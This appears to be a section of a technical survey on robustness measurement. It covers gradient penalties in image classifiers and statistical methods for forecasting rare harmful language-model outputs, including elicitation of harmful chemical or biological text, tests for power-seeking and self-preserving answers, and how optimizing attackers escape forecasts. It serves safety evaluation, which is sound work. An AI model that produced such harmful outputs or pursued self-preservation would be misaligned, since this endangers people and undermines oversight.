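On CIFAR-10, the margin reward gave 57.9% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.2 and 50.0% at length 0.4, compared with 61.8% and 47.0% for adversarial training. Training with it took about as long as ordinary training. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy of any of these networks could be lower than reported.

### Gradients on training and test images

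A gradient penalty on the training set can lower the mean gradient size only over training images. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, that mean fell while the gradients on test images grew. After about 50 epochs, the gradients on training images no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training, but those on test images still scaled with the square root of the number of input values, as in an untrained network. The researchers suggest that a network may revert to its initial gradient behaviour away from the training points, but they also mention that robust training may need more data.

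This was not visible in test accuracy, which kept improving, but the test loss began to rise at about the same point in training as the gradients. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest reduced accuracy slightly and made the networks considerably less vulnerable. Anyone who uses an average gradient to measure robustness should therefore compute it on held-out images.

### A mean made up of two groups

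Even a mean over held-out images can combine very different values. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and split the images by whether the model misclassified them after ten-step PGD.

| Model | Training | Mean gradient norm | Where PGD failed | Where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
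| Swin-L | Adversarial | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |

For the adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD succeeded on 41% of images, and these account for 83% of the mean gradient size. The typical robust image has a gradient less than a third as large as the mean.

The gap between the groups is partly due to errors the model makes without any attack. The Swin-B misclassifies 23% of the unperturbed images, and these make up more than half of the group on which PGD "succeeded". The gradient of the usual loss is large whenever the model is confidently wrong. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found two peaks in the distribution of gradient norms and traced them mostly to these misclassified images.

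Their gradient-penalized Swin-B had far more small gradients among its misclassified images. This may help explain why it matched the adversarially trained network's average gradient but not its robustness. Flattening the loss around an image that the model already misclassifies lowers the penalty but doesn't raise robust accuracy.

The ordinary ResNet-50 is an extreme case. PGD failed on only 25 of the 10,000 images, and their average gradient norm was 0.030, about 400 times smaller than for the robust images of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. AutoAttack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero, so all 25 images were in fact fragile. PGD had probably failed on them only because their gradients were so small.

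### Scoring each image and class

Han and colleagues score each image separately instead of averaging over images. The score is the share of an image's noisy copies that the model assigns to the same class as the original. They argue that adversarial robustness is too coarse for scoring individual images. An image counts as non-robust whether 1% or 99% of its neighbourhood is misclassified, although random noise is far more likely to cause an error in the second case.

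Their fast formula for this share treats the boundaries between classes as flat. It stayed accurate at higher noise levels for models trained with stronger gradient penalties.

On CIFAR-10, images with low scores tended to have neutral colours and an object that resembled its background, while images with high scores were bright, with strong contrast. A small network trained to tell high-scoring from low-scoring images was right on 92% of test images, but the same network trained to separate images by the model's softmax confidence was right on only 58%. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that their score identifies vulnerable images better than confidence does. The test more directly measures how visibly the two groups of images differ.

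Robustness also varies by class. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, pullovers were much less robust to noise than sandals. People who depend on the weaker class would not see this difference in an overall average.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Language model developers test hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, and users then send billions a day. The worst of those may be far worse than any prompt in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much worse by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in the test.

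Language models usually draw their answers at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal today may produce a harmful answer tomorrow. Jones and colleagues call the probability p that a prompt produces a given bad output its elicitation probability. This contains much more information than a single answer, because two prompts that both led to refusals may have probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹². The forecast works as follows:

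1. Estimate p for each of m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. This is the predicted score of the worst of n prompts.

Converting the score back to a probability gives a power law,

−log p_worst(n) = C · n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

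The slope a is negative, and the paper's formula for the score has the wrong sign in front of b. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the factor is 2/3.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
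| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail in which log S is a linear function of the score. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel type by analogy with the power laws for language model training and by how well it fits, but they have no proof that it must apply.

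### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each prompt, they computed the probability p of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p, using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores instead of the ten highest. Errors in the table are in powers of ten, so 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

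| Forecast | Mean error, fit to the tail | Mean error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a probability threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal fit underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, while the tail fit did so 34% of the time. This is the more important difference because underestimates create false confidence. The mean and standard deviation depend mostly on typical prompts, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

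An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The mean error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. The method fits a line to only ten points and does not provide error bars.

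The errors were much smaller when the probabilities were larger. In a test that counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information, the mean error for the worst prompt was 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and measured how often a model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predicted maximum probability was off by 5 percentage points on average.

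The forecasts of at least one bad output went up to 500,000 prompts, although the runs above 100,000 had to reuse some. Jones and colleagues expect the law to extend to billions. Forecasting that far from 1,000 test prompts would mean extrapolating over six powers of ten, about twice as many as in the longest forecast they checked.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a narrower problem under tighter control. They estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular next token (a word or word fragment) on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to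 be useful, and obtained the true values from 4.3 billion samples.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output common, then reweights the samples to correct for the change. If an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ happens in 10% of the altered samples, each occurrence gets an average weight of 10⁻⁷. The two versions Wu and Hilton tested use gradients to find tokens that make the rare output more likely.

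The main version of activation extrapolation splits the model's last internal vector for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method does not look for inputs that produce the output.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because training a model to lower its importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, finding inputs that fail and training on them. This can't reduce failures that the search misses. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output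 as random.

Their experiments used inputs of independently drawn tokens and single-token outputs, which are far from the long answers that matter in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the single-token setting and adds adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For instance, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine conditional probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate by sampling.

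Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to full answers, using a less safe version of the model to produce harmful answers more often. Their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to get around the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once. With 10,000 tries per question, Llama did so for 74.0% and Qwen for 63.9%, a clear difference that did not show up with one answer per question.

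An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes by the judge can greatly affect results over 10,000 tries. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag 63% of questions at least once. However, the judge flagged only 17.9% of questions at least once for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models. If the judge is equally reliable on all models, its false alarm rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to explain the results for Llama and Qwen.

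### When someone searches for the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Their "worst of 100,000" is the worst prompt that 100,000 random draws should contain, not the worst prompt that exists. They state that they do not study changes in the distribution or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a question can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

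An attacker who optimizes prompts does not draw from the sampled distribution, and deliberate attacks have produced harmful outputs from models that behave well on ordinary prompts. A forecast based on random prompts therefore gives no upper limit on the success of such an attack. For accidental failures, however, Jones and colleagues argue that optimization can overstate the risk by finding failures so rare that they would never come up in use. It can also miss failures if it searches in the wrong place.

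Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure probability on a distribution wide enough to include every input the model could receive. If every possible input has a probability of at least w, and the total probability of failure is below w, then no input fails, so an average over inputs would be enough to establish worst-case robustness. But with the vocabulary of 48,262 tokens in their models, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ different prompts of 30 tokens, so w can be at most about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, while their experiments covered probabilities down to 10⁻⁹.
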